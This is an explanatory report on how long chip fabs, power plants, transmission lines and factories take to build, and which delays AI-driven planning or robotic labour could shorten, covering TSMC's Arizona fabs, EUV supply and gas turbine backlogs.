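# How long it takes to build chip fabs, power plants, transmission lines and factories, and which delays AI could remove

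## What is a lead time, and what is it made of?

Industrial projects vary widely in how long they take to build, and size explains only part of the difference. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. SunZia, a power line of about 550 miles between New Mexico and Arizona, needed only two years of work in the field, but planning its route and getting it approved took 17 years, according to *SunZia Wind and Transmission project brings sustainable power to Southwest US* (Parent, Symank and Bond, 2025).

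These waits slow the wider economy, which grows by building more plants and more lines between them and gets nothing from any of them until they run. If AI did the planning and robots did the labour, only some parts of the wait would shrink. Identifying those parts requires fairly strict definitions, because the same terms mean very different things in different published build times.

### The terms

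*Lead time* runs from the decision to build or order something until it is in use. *Construction time* runs only from breaking ground to a finished structure, so it leaves out the approvals before and the start-up after. It is easy to compare one project's construction time with another's lead time by accident. The contrast between Tesla's Shanghai factory and SunZia comes close to this, because Shanghai's time is counted from groundbreaking, while SunZia's 17 years ended before its construction began. Comparing construction times is fairer, and gives 8 months for Shanghai and two years for SunZia.

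Equipment that a project buys from a manufacturer has a lead time of its own, and much of it can be plain queueing. The *fabrication cycle* is the time a factory spends making one unit once work on it begins. The *backlog* is the stock of orders that the factory has accepted and not yet delivered, and it gives a rough forecast:

wait for a new order ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output

If a factory completes 100 power transformers a year (large units that change voltage between parts of the grid) and has 300 on order, a new customer waits about three years, even if each transformer spends only four months in the workshop. Halving those four months shortens the wait only if the factory then ships more transformers per year. Buyers can pay for a *slot reservation*, which holds a place in the production schedule before they sign a firm order.

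A project ends with two more periods. *Commissioning* means testing and starting up a finished plant until its owner accepts it for regular operation. *Ramp-up* is the period after first production in which output and quality rise to their planned level. Both can take substantial time. SunZia's transmission line was live in 2025, but testing continued through the first quarter of 2026, according to WECC, the reliability council for the western US grid. Full operation began in June (Groom, 2026, *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades*).

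### Where the clock starts and stops

In July 2026 the chipmaker Micron poured the first concrete for a fab (a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers) in Clay, New York. *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (Obando, 2026) reports that the pour came more than a quarter ahead of the original schedule. *Micron to begin work on $100 billion New York megafab imminently* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the same site is about five years behind its original schedule. These can both be true, because the first compares the concrete pour with what was presumably a recent construction plan, while the second compares the first real output with Micron's original plan.

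Lead time at the site can also be measured between other dates. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, counts about four years from the announcement in 2022 to the first concrete. TrendForce's *Micron to Break Ground on U.S.'s Largest Chip Plant in New York* (2026) gives 16 January 2026 for the groundbreaking and 2045 for the fourth and last fab. In a May presentation, Micron (2026) gave 2030 for the first finished wafer, and *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) still gave that date in December.

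| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Building work on the first fab, planned for late 2026 | Building finished, spring 2028 (planned) | about 1.5 years |
| Announcement, 2022 | First concrete, July 2026 | about 4 years |
| Groundbreaking, January 2026 | First wafer, 2030 (planned) | 4 to 5 years |
| Announcement, 2022 | First wafer, 2030 (planned) | about 8 years |
| Announcement, 2022 | All four fabs complete, 2045 (planned) | about 23 years |

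Every row is a defensible answer to how long Micron takes to build in New York. Even "first production" is ambiguous. 박 expects the first memory chips from 2029, while Tom's Hardware reports that the fab will start operations as early as the first quarter of 2029 but produce tangible output only by 2030. Epoch AI acknowledges the same difficulty in a footnote to its estimates of lead times for AI computing capacity. For a new fab, it starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay and stops somewhere between the first chips, very few of which may work, and production at full capacity.

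Nuclear power has firmer conventions, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a register of the world's reactors. Construction time is usually measured from first concrete to grid connection. Under the IAEA's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports*, construction starts with the first major placement of concrete for the base of the reactor building, so it excludes excavation and licensing. A reactor counts as operational from its first connection to the grid. Commercial operation begins later, when the contractors hand the plant over to its owner after a "trial operation". For the three reactors that joined the grid in 2025, World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) gives construction times from 62 months for a Chinese unit to 163 months for an Indian one.

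Forecast completion dates are defined less consistently than recorded ones. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an independent survey of the industry, points out that owners often announce a date for "commissioning", "completion" or "commercial operation", while the statistics later use grid connection. Lead times also depend on whether stoppages are counted. Work stopped for part of the time on most of the reactors that have been under construction for more than ten years. The World Nuclear Association's chart *Construction period by construction start date* (2016) leaves out the periods in which politics stalled a project. This is reasonable for measuring how fast people can build a reactor, but it understates how long the electricity takes to arrive.

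### The usual order of the work

The developer of a large project first secures the land, surveys it, and designs the plant in enough detail to apply for approvals. These include environmental review, land-use and building permits, and, for a power plant, a place in the *interconnection queue*, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. Design and approvals can overlap substantially. SunZia's route approval took 17 years and its design and construction took six, but only about 20 years passed between the first plans in 2006 and full operation in 2026, so about three years of design work must have happened while permits were pending.

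Talks about financing also start early, but the owners commit the money at the *final investment decision*, often after the main approvals. Epoch AI notes that permitting can start before the funding is in place. The owners then order equipment, starting with the slowest items. In 2021 an ASML executive told Morning Brew that an EUV machine, the tool that prints the finest patterns on leading-edge chips, took about two years from order. A buyer can put up the building during that wait, provided the money is committed in time.

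Civil works (earthmoving, foundations, the building itself) usually cannot begin before the permits are granted. Micron (2026) said it was ready to prepare the ground in New York only once it had its environmental review and permit approvals. Equipment installation follows the civil works, then commissioning and ramp-up. Within a single building, these last stages are hard to reorder. Will Hunt, an analyst at Georgetown University, gave Morning Brew rough durations for a fab in 2021: a year or more for the building, another year to install the tools and qualify them for production, and three months or more to reach volume output.

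Stages overlap much more across a large site, because one part can start up while another is still being excavated. In the winter of 2025–26, SunZia's owner was commissioning turbines in the northern section of its wind farm while crews were still building in two southern zones, according to Pattern Energy's *SunZia Construction*. Epoch AI expects very large data centres to save time the same way, building by building, though owners may want to learn from the early buildings before they commit to the later ones, in which case the work would have to be done in sequence.

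### The critical path

Because steps overlap, the length of a project is not the sum of its parts. It depends on the *critical path*, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US government's audit office, defines as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". Every other step has some *float*, the time it can slip before the finish date moves. Suppose a small power plant needs two lines of work before anyone can install and test the equipment, which takes another 3 months:

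- Order the transformer and wait for it: 36 months.
- Get the permits (12 months), then build (18 months): 30 months.

The total is max(36, 12 + 18) + 3 = 39 months. If robots did the building in 9 months instead of the 18 that people needed, the second line would fall from 30 months to 21, but the total would still be max(36, 21) + 3 = 39 months. The building would stand empty for longer. It might cost less, but it would not deliver electricity any earlier.

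Suppose instead that building still takes 18 months but the transformer arrives 10 months sooner, after 26. The total becomes max(26, 30) + 3 = 33 months, a saving of only 6 months, because permits and building together now take longer than the transformer. In real projects too, the critical path often changes during the life of the project, according to *Scheduling Basics* (2021), a guide from Florida's transport department (FDOT). Estimates of how much time a faster method would save on a whole project are nearly always too high when they ignore this change.

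The critical path is harder to find when the delay is a wait rather than a task, and on large projects such waits can last years. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* gives a small example from house-building, in which a heating and ventilation inspection takes one day and the contractor's office then needs two days for paperwork. The scheduler has entered the paperwork as a gap between two tasks. That gap uses up all the float, so the inspection is listed as critical and the paperwork is not. Managers who try to speed up the inspection are therefore targeting the wrong step. GAO recommends entering waits such as document reviews and materials deliveries as activities, so that someone can monitor and perhaps shorten them.

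### Four sources of delay

The time a project takes comes mainly from four sources, which are physical work, equipment supply, permitting and financing. Physical work is the digging, building, installing and testing on site. Some of it has a *minimum time*, the shortest duration that physics, chemistry or necessary testing allows with a given method. Equipment supply is the wait for equipment that others make. Permitting covers every approval the project needs, whether from an environmental agency, a court or a grid operator. Financing includes the time it takes to raise money and the time owners hesitate because they doubt that demand will last.

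A ten-year project's lead time doesn't divide neatly into shares that add up to 100%, partly because delays can overlap. If a permit and a transformer both take three years from the same starting day, removing either delay alone saves nothing, but removing both saves three years.

The sources of delay also affect one another. Lenders typically wait for permits before providing money, owners don't order equipment without that money, and meanwhile other buyers take the places in the manufacturer's schedule. Attributing the lost months to any one of these causes is arbitrary. American interconnection queues are a documented example of this kind of interaction. The grid operator's studies assign each proposed power plant the cost of the grid upgrades it requires, and *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists high upgrade costs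 among the likely reasons developers withdraw. In those cases, an approval step has become a financing problem. Federal reforms also now require larger deposits from developers who apply to join the queue. Any breakdown of a lead time by cause is therefore approximate, and a precise-looking percentage deserves some suspicion.

### Records, survivors and old data

Fast builds get more attention than ordinary ones. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI puts typical lead times for a data centre of that class at one to two years. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 8 months, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months for a new factory in China and two years or more in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière. Data on projects in progress can also make builds look faster than usual. A separate Epoch AI dataset, which times US data centres from the start of construction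 to gigawatt scale, covers only the largest campuses and dates each milestone to the earliest point at which the researchers expect the site to have reached it.

Average lead times leave out failed projects. The time from grid application to operation can be measured only for plants that start operating, and most do not. Of the capacity that applied to connect to the US grid between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Nuclear construction times also exclude failed projects, because the IAEA lists reactors that their owners cancelled during construction under a separate heading.

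Even for projects that get built, the data are incomplete. Rand and colleagues found that the typical plant completed in 2024 had taken 55 months from its interconnection request to commercial operation, but they had an in-service date for only 72% of operational projects. Interconnection.fyi, the company that led the data collection for that survey, gives a median of 5.1 years for the same year, about half a year longer. Its median for plants completed in 2025 is 5.9 years. Those plants joined the queue around 2019 or 2020, before the current interconnection reforms took effect. If waits stay near that length, the waits of today's applicants will not show up in completion statistics until the early 2030s.

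## How long does it take to build a semiconductor fab?

A leading-edge fab takes roughly three to five years from the start of construction to full output. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, as saying on an April 2026 earnings call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. Focus Taiwan reported the second period as the time needed "to begin mass production". That is a different endpoint from full output, because a fab already sells chips while it ramps up. Before construction starts, design and approvals take about six months in Taiwan and more than a year in the US.

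### What makes a fab slow to build

A fab's floor, air and water are part of the manufacturing process, whereas most factory buildings only shelter the machines. A speck of dust or a slight tremor can spoil a leading-edge chip, so fabs need sites away from highways, airports and railways, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Builders set the production floor on a heavy, stiff concrete structure that damps vibration. In the cleanroom above it, filtered air flows down from the ceiling and carries particles out through a perforated floor, and pumps and pipes fill the level below. The site also needs its own ultrapure water plant and pipes for gases that are often toxic or flammable. Crews must weld the gas pipes cleanly and test them for leaks. VerWey reports that a modern fab uses about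 five million gallons of water a day, and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

At an industry conference in early 2025, Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs, gave figures for building a large one. According to Semiconductor Digest, construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement, 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 5,600 miles of cabling. The cleanroom covers about 40,000 square metres and holds about 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to power, water, gas and exhaust. That makes about 100,000 connections (the magazine prints "over 50,000", which is too low given its other figures). The building costs $4–6 billion, out of a total investment of more than $20 billion.

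A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so 30 to 40 million hours over two years means an average of 7,500 to 10,000 people on site. This fits TSMC (2022), which reports that more than 10,000 construction workers had helped build its Arizona site by the end of 2022. Finishing the same work in 13 months would take 14,000 to 18,000 people, or longer hours. Adding workers helps less towards the end, when pipefitters and electricians have to share a crowded cleanroom and keep it clean.

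### The stages and their durations

Design and approvals take 6 to 20 months, depending mostly on the country. In the US, permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a larger fab, according to a 2017 report by the president's science advisers, cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Owners can start construction before choosing the fab's technology. TSMC's Wei said in January 2026 that construction of a second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, had begun and that the choice of technology would depend on customers and the market (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). Three months later, TSMC said the fab would make 3-nanometre chips (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*).

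Crews next build the shell (the foundations, frame and roof), then fit out the cleanroom and the water, gas and electrical systems. Published schedules seldom separate the two stages, because one part of a building can be nearly clean while another still lacks walls. At TSMC's first Arizona fab, the two stages together took between one and two years, from groundbreaking in 2021 to the arrival of the first tools in December 2022. Late deliveries can delay the fit-out. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, written soon after the US passed its chip subsidies in 2022, found that mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems had arrived late on too many recent projects, even when the owners had ordered them well in advance and the suppliers had confirmed the orders.

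Will Hunt roughly estimated in 2021 that installing and qualifying the tools takes about another year. Technicians move each tool in, connect it and run test wafers until its results are within tolerance. Engineers then have to get the whole line to produce usable chips consistently, and each customer has to qualify its own designs on that line, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) points out. In Arizona, TSMC needed about two years to go from moving in the first tools to volume production.

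According to Wei, ramp-up takes one to two years. It is slow because each wafer spends months on the production line, and engineers discover many faults only after it comes out.

A fab for a new generation of chips takes longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14 (which TSMC plans to produce from 2028), build the capacity and ramp it up. Research takes up a good part of that time. TSMC starts each new generation in Taiwan, close to its research staff, and its foreign fabs later use processes that already work. The build times in Arizona and Japan are therefore for fabs that copy a known process.

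### Taiwan, the US and the regions between

Exyte's regional comparison is the most quoted figure on fab build times, and Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives it by stage. The table below compares it with VerWey's averages for 635 new fabs, which come from an industry database and cover the time from the start of construction to the start of production.

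| Region | Exyte: construction starts after (months) | Exyte: construction (months) | Exyte: total (months) | CSET: construction start to production, 1990–2020 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 (all of Southeast Asia) |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 (with the Middle East) |
| US | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 (the Americas) |

Exyte's totals run from the start of permitting and design until the fab can start wafer production. They exclude ramp-up and the time the owner spends choosing a site and raising money. The totals may be too low for every region, because Exyte gives a range for permitting and design, such as 14 to 20 months in the US and 6 to 13 in Taiwan, but starts construction at the low end. Design work may continue after construction begins. If the range instead reflects how much approval times vary between projects,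 a fab at the high end would take 44 months in the US and 26 in Taiwan.

A fab takes 19 months longer to build in the US than in Taiwan, with eight of those months added before construction starts and 11 during construction. Getting permits as quickly as in Taiwan would therefore close less than half of the US gap. Europe takes four months longer than Taiwan before construction and, like the US, 11 months longer during it.

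VerWey's 30-year averages make the US look much better than Exyte's figures do, but the average time to build an American fab rose 38%, from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. The average that decade was 642 days in Taiwan and 675 in China. American fabs therefore took about nine months longer than Taiwanese ones, close to Exyte's gap of 11 months. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the gap is real, since VerWey's figures come from a database and Exyte's from a contractor's experience. VerWey's 2010s averages for the US and Taiwan are both six to eight months longer than Exyte's construction times, most likely because Exyte stops counting when a fab "can start wafer production", some months before it records any production.

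Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's data but the second fastest in Exyte's. Both may be right, because VerWey's average covers the whole region since 1990, while Exyte describes recent practice in two countries. VerWey counts only new sites, though much of the industry's growth comes from expanding existing ones.

Size doesn't explain the differences. Between 1990 and 2020, China built 32 fabs that can each start at least 100,000 wafers a month, while the US built none that large. The 32 fabs took 655 days to build on average, less than the average for Chinese fabs of all sizes.

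Exyte's explanation begins with working hours. Taiwanese sites run day and night, while American and European sites generally do not. Three shifts provide up to three times the working hours of one, so if the extra shifts were anywhere near as productive as the first, they alone could explain why construction takes 13 months instead of 24.

Blaschitz puts more weight on the experience of Taiwanese builders, who do this work every day and can therefore use drawings that leave out half of what a Western drawing shows. Their suppliers are nearby and equally experienced. In the US, McKinsey found few builders with the necessary expertise and said that large-scale fab construction had not occurred for more than 20 years. This is somewhat overstated, since VerWey counts 22 new American fabs in the 2010s, but that was down from 55 in the 1990s and is a small number for a whole country's contractors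 to learn from.

Practice may explain some of this pattern, but not all of it. The US built fewer fabs and became slower, while China went from 75 new fabs in the 2000s to 95 in the 2010s and its average build time fell from 747 days to 675. But Taiwan built about the same number in each of three decades (27, 30 and 27), and its average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642, so something besides practice also affects build times. Slow construction may also cause countries to build fewer fabs, since companies have good reason to avoid places where building is slow.

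### TSMC in Arizona

If repetition makes fabs faster to build, the effect should be clearest where one company builds the same kind of plant several times on one site. TSMC has been doing this in Phoenix since 2021, and broke ground on its fifth fab there on 4 December 2026.

| Arizona fab | Construction starts | First tools arrive | Volume production | Start to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2021 | December 2022 | fourth quarter of 2024 | 3 to 4 years |
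| Second | by December 2022 | fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) | second half of 2027 (planned) | about 5 years |
| Third | spring 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | by the end of the decade (planned) | no exact date |
| Fourth | site preparation under way in July 2026 | no date | no date | – |
| Fifth | December 2026 | no date | no date | – |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took at most four years from groundbreaking to high-volume production. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) puts the groundbreaking in 2021, and TSMC dates high-volume production to the fourth quarter of 2024. The fab is often said to have taken nearly five years, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, relaying a report by the newspaper Nikkei, counts "from groundbreaking to production start". That is too long given these dates, but about right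 if counted from 2020, when TSMC chose Phoenix.

Most of the trouble at the first fab came after the building was ready for tools. According to Fortune (2024), TSMC could not find enough skilled people to install advanced equipment, and there were disputes over safety and management. The company moved its target for full production from 2024 to 2025, then reached high volume slightly ahead of the new date.

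TSMC's second Arizona fab has taken longer than its first. When TSMC announced in December 2022 that construction had started, it expected production in 2026. It later moved this to 2027 or 2028, and in January 2026 brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. Construction was complete by July 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025). A year later, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that the first tools were still not due until the fourth quarter of 2026, more than a year after the structure was finished. Possible reasons include slow tool deliveries, a schedule that TSMC had drawn up for production in 2028, and unfinished cleanroom work inside a structure that counted as complete. In any of these cases, building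 the structure faster would not have produced chips any earlier.

TSMC took about two years to go from installing the first tools to volume production at its first Phoenix fab, and plans to take about one year at the second. It now has trained technicians in Phoenix and a working fab next door. The shorter timeline is still a plan, but TSMC has recently been moving the production date earlier.

The third fab shows no such improvement in its early stages. TSMC had broken ground by 1 May 2025, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), and Chen gives September 2027 for its first tools. That is about 28 months, whereas the first fab reached that point in under two years. If the third fab then follows the second's one-year schedule, it will reach volume production in late 2028, about three and a half years after groundbreaking, which is no faster than the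 first. A TSMC executive told Nikkei in early 2025 that the company now knew which local contractors it could work with, and Nikkei reported a plan to build at close to the usual Taiwanese pace of two years. The 28 months is fairly close to that pace if the endpoint is a building ready to receive tools, but TSMC has not yet matched it in Arizona if the endpoint is volume production.

### Kumamoto, Idaho, New York and Ohio

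TSMC built its first fabs in Kumamoto, Japan, and in Arizona at about the same time. Construction in Kumamoto started in April 2022, the building opened in February 2024, and volume production began late that year, about two years and eight months after the start. The first Arizona fab began volume production in the same quarter, but its construction had started at least several months earlier. Part of the difference is that Kumamoto makes older, specialised chips, which need fewer steps and no EUV machines. The second Kumamoto fab will be a better comparison, since it will make the same 3-nanometre chips as the second Arizona fab. TSMC plans to start volume production at the second Kumamoto fab in 2028. If it does, that fab will have taken two to three years from the start of construction, compared with about five for the one in Arizona.

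Micron provides a similar comparison within the US. It announced new memory fabs in Idaho and New York within weeks of each other in autumn 2022. In December 2025, Micron expected the Idaho fab's first wafers in mid-2027. New York's are due in 2030, about three years later. The Idaho fab is beside Micron's headquarters and existing research fab in Boise, while the New York site was undeveloped land and had to pass a long environmental review.

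Intel's Ohio project has been delayed the most. The company broke ground near Columbus in September 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. TrendForce later reported that the start had moved to the end of 2026, and in February 2025 Intel postponed it again, to 2030 or 2031. On that schedule, the first Ohio fab will take eight years or more from groundbreaking to production. Very little of that time reflects how fast a fab can be built, because Intel deliberately slowed the work to save money while it lacked customers. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel also cancelled fabs in three other countries and then ran out of capacity.

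The 19-month gap in Exyte's table is smaller than the delays in these cases. The owner's decision to wait delayed the Ohio project by at least five years, and approvals and site preparation delayed Micron's New York project by about three. Still, a difference of one or two years between countries is large for a chipmaker, whose product may be out of date a few years later.

### Tools

Even with a permit, a crew and the money, a new fab has to wait for about 2,000 tools, which few companies make. EUV machines are the extreme case because only ASML makes them. Its annual reports show that it sold between 40 and 53 a year from 2021 to 2025. Each machine ships in 40 freight containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to ASML's description in VerWey's brief. As of 2021, the wait for an EUV machine was two years, about as long as Wei's lower figure for building a whole fab.

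ASML can build more of these machines only if its suppliers expand first. The mirrors come from a single supplier, the German optics company Zeiss, and the high-powered lasers from another German firm, Trumpf. Both need specialised plants and staff. Other toolmakers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Tom's Hardware noted in early 2025 that ASML and Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, had backlogs worth billions of dollars and could speed up deliveries only by building new production capacity. It therefore doubted that faster construction in Arizona would bring TSMC's chips forward by as much.

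Demand has jumped since then. In September 2026, Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's deputy chief operating officers, told a conference in Taipei that by July the company's forecast of the equipment it would need had risen to 1.9 times its level at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. Tom's Hardware puts the forecast at 1.5 times the original by the end of March, while a Korean report of the same talk, 박 (2026), *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, puts it at 1.25 times.

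The cause is the number of fabs being built at once. According to 박, TSMC is building or expanding 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, whereas it used to work on four or five at a time. The Taiwanese figure includes advanced packaging plants, which assemble finished chips and need no EUV machines. But if ten of the new plants make leading-edge chips and each needs 15 EUV machines, TSMC will need 150, which is three years of ASML's output at 50 a year. Samsung, Intel, Micron and SK Hynix are also buying EUV machines from ASML.

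TSMC's statements about this have varied. In April, Wei said that the company was trying hard to bring equipment deliveries forward and that supply was still very tight. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that TSMC prepares capacity with its toolmakers well in advance and did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion. By September, Hou was saying that the company could not meet all its customers' demand. Huang's statement may have been true of the plan at the time, if suppliers had promised enough tools for it, but the plan was growing every few months. A toolmaker that needs two years to deliver cannot keep up with a forecast that nearly doubles in about half a year.

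TSMC's spending has risen much less than its forecast. Between January and July 2026, it raised its capital budget for the year by about 15%, from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. TSMC will presumably receive and pay for much of the extra equipment in 2027 or later.

In the meantime, TSMC is trying to get more wafers out of every existing line, and in Taiwan it is converting tools from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production. Neither requires a new building, and the converted tools are already in place. But conversion reduces 5-nanometre capacity and can't meet all the demand for 3-nanometre chips, so TSMC is also adding three new 3-nanometre fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

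## How long does it take to build a power plant?

Construction takes roughly one to two years for a solar farm, three to four for a large gas plant, and five to ten for a nuclear reactor. Planning and approvals add a year or two for solar, and added about five years for the newest American reactors.

*Solar + Storage*, from the US solar industry's trade association, SEIA, gives average development times of 1.4 years for solar, 1.7 for batteries, 1.75 for onshore wind, 2.6 for a gas turbine, 4 for a combined-cycle gas plant and 15.3 for nuclear. These figures probably don't share a starting point. SEIA's *We Need Solar and Storage to Address the Energy Emergency* includes applying to connect to the grid among the steps of a power project, and this typically happens more than four years before an American plant opens. The solar figure can therefore cover little more than construction, while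 the nuclear figure matches the time from licence application to first power at the country's newest reactors. *Energy development times*, from the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, counts every type from first consideration to full output. It gives about four years for large solar farms and 13 for nuclear, so nuclear takes about three times as long as solar, compared with more than ten times as long in SEIA's figures.

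| Plant | Construction time | Total lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 14 months, land clearing to completion (US, 600 MW, 2024–25) | 41 months, design to end of commissioning (Australia, up to 2023) |
| Battery | 12 to 20 months (US, planning assumption and recent average) | – |
| Onshore wind | 21 months (US, recent average) | 53 months, idea to operation (Australia, up to 2023) |
| Combined-cycle gas | 46 months, site preparation to full output (Saudi Arabia, 2023–27, end planned) | 4 years (US, recent average); longer for new orders |
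| Gas turbine without a steam stage | 24 months, site preparation to first power (Saudi Arabia, 2023–25) | about 3 years, order to operation (US, 2023–26, end planned) |
| Trailer-mounted gas generators | under 4 months (US, 2024) | – |
| Nuclear reactor | 5 to 6.5 years in China (2019–26), 10 in the US (2013–24), first concrete to grid | 15 years, licence application to grid (US, 2008–23) |
| Large dam | 8.6 years on average (worldwide, 1934–2007) | – |

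### Solar farms and batteries

A solar farm is thousands of nearly identical rows of panels. One crew drives the posts, the next mounts the frames and a third attaches the panels, and each moves to the next block of land as soon as it finishes. A developer in a hurry can start a second set of crews at the other end of the site, where they hardly get in the way of the first. Roughly,

building time ≈ set-up + (number of blocks × time per block) ÷ number of crews

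so a larger farm need not take longer, provided the developer can find the crews and the panels.

SynMax's *Solar Construction Trends* (2026), which uses satellite images to time the construction of 125 American solar farms, supports this fairly well. The 600 MW Hornet farm in Texas went from land clearing to completion in about 14 months. Stoneridge, also in Texas but a sixth of the size, took about 27. SynMax scores each week for visible progress and counted 64 active weeks at Hornet and 72 at Stoneridge, so Hornet's builders must have finished far more in each one. SynMax concludes that the contractor and the supply chain matter more than the location. Two farms are weak evidence for that, but the wider dataset also shows that larger farms take less time per megawatt. Once the first structure is up, farms under 100 MW typically need about 2.5 times as many days per megawatt as those of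 250 MW or more. At that ratio, a farm with five times the capacity would take only about twice as long to finish from that point.

A farm built from repeated units can also start generating power before it is finished. If it switches on in six equal blocks, one a month, then by the time the last block starts, the first five will have generated as much electricity as the whole farm would in two and a half months.

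Batteries are simpler still, because they arrive in pre-assembled containers and the site work is mostly concrete pads, cables and a transformer. In its modelling, the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, has assumed that a 50 MW battery takes one year, compared with two for solar, three for onshore wind and four for a medium-sized hydro plant.

American solar farms took about 60 days longer to go from first structure to completion in 2025 than in 2024, which SynMax attributes to tariffs on panels. Wind and solar projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 escaped a tighter deadline for federal tax credits, so some developers will have cleared land long before they were ready to build. This may soon make construction times look longer in the statistics.

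Much of the time it takes to build a solar or wind farm passes before construction starts. Western Sydney University's *Renewable projects are getting built faster* describes a study of 170 Australian wind and solar farms completed between 2000 and 2023. A wind farm there takes about 53 months from idea to operation, and most of that is planning and approvals. Wind farms started before 2016 took more than 88 months. A solar farm takes about 41 months. According to ANU's version of the article, construction and commissioning take 21 of those months, up from 18 because of new rules.

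### Gas plants

In a combined-cycle plant, a gas turbine drives one generator, and its hot exhaust boils water for a steam turbine that drives another. Crews first level the site and pour foundations, then set the gas turbines and their generators in place and connect fuel, cooling and power lines. The gas turbines can then run while crews continue work on the boilers and the steam turbine.

Power Magazine's *Speed as Strategy* gives unusually complete dates for a fast example, the 1,179 MW Rabigh plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast:

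- July 2023: site preparation begins.
- May 2024: the owner awards the construction contract.
- July 2025: the first gas turbine fires, and supplies the grid four days later.
- October 2025: 700 MW is in commercial operation, without the steam stage.
- May 2027 (planned): the whole plant is complete.

The magazine counts from the contract, which gives 14 months to first fire and about 35 to completion, compared with a usual 40 to 42. But crews had already spent ten months preparing the site before the contract, and interim agreements had let the builders order critical equipment early. Counted from the start of site work, first power took 24 months and the full plant will take 46. The project was still fast, but its owner saved much of the time by committing money before the contract was final. The builders saved some of the rest by having up to 2,500 people on site, working two shifts where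 necessary, and by testing equipment on diesel generators instead of waiting for permanent power.

American schedules are similar. According to Cook (2026), builders were due to arrive at the site of a 1,425 MW combined-cycle plant in Georgia in spring 2026, and the plant was due to be running in 2029. Epoch AI gives a historical range of two to six years for large American power plants in general.

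The wait for a turbine now usually determines how long a project takes, as these build times once did. According to Argus Media, manufacturers were reporting lead times of up to seven or eight years in mid-2026, about twice as long as Rabigh will take from bare ground to full output. Buyers who ordered early faced much shorter waits. Utility Dive reports that Georgia Power ordered three large turbines for its Plant Yates in 2023, just before lead times began to climb, and planned to have the first running by December 2026. Utilities in Kentucky had to pay GE Vernova $25 million just to reserve a turbine for a plant due to open in 2030, according to GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025).

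Suppose a turbine takes seven years to arrive and the plant then needs 18 months of work. If robots did that work twice as fast, the total would fall only from 8.5 years to 7.75.

### Nuclear reactors, from licence to grid

Licensing comes first. Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, applied in 2008 for a combined licence to build and operate two new reactors and received it in 2012, according to *A series of firsts delivers new Plant Vogtle units* (Schneider, 2025). The reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, was not certified until December 2011. The Fukushima accident in Japan delayed the licence by at least ten months, according to *Vogtle 3 & 4 Challenges Faced & Overcome* (Echols, 2024).

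Crews poured the first concrete for Vogtle 3 in March 2013. In November 2016 they lowered the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel, into place. They then had to connect the vessel to its cooling circuit and install the pipes, cables and valves around it. The reactor reached the grid more than six years after the vessel was lowered in, so most of the construction time came after that step.

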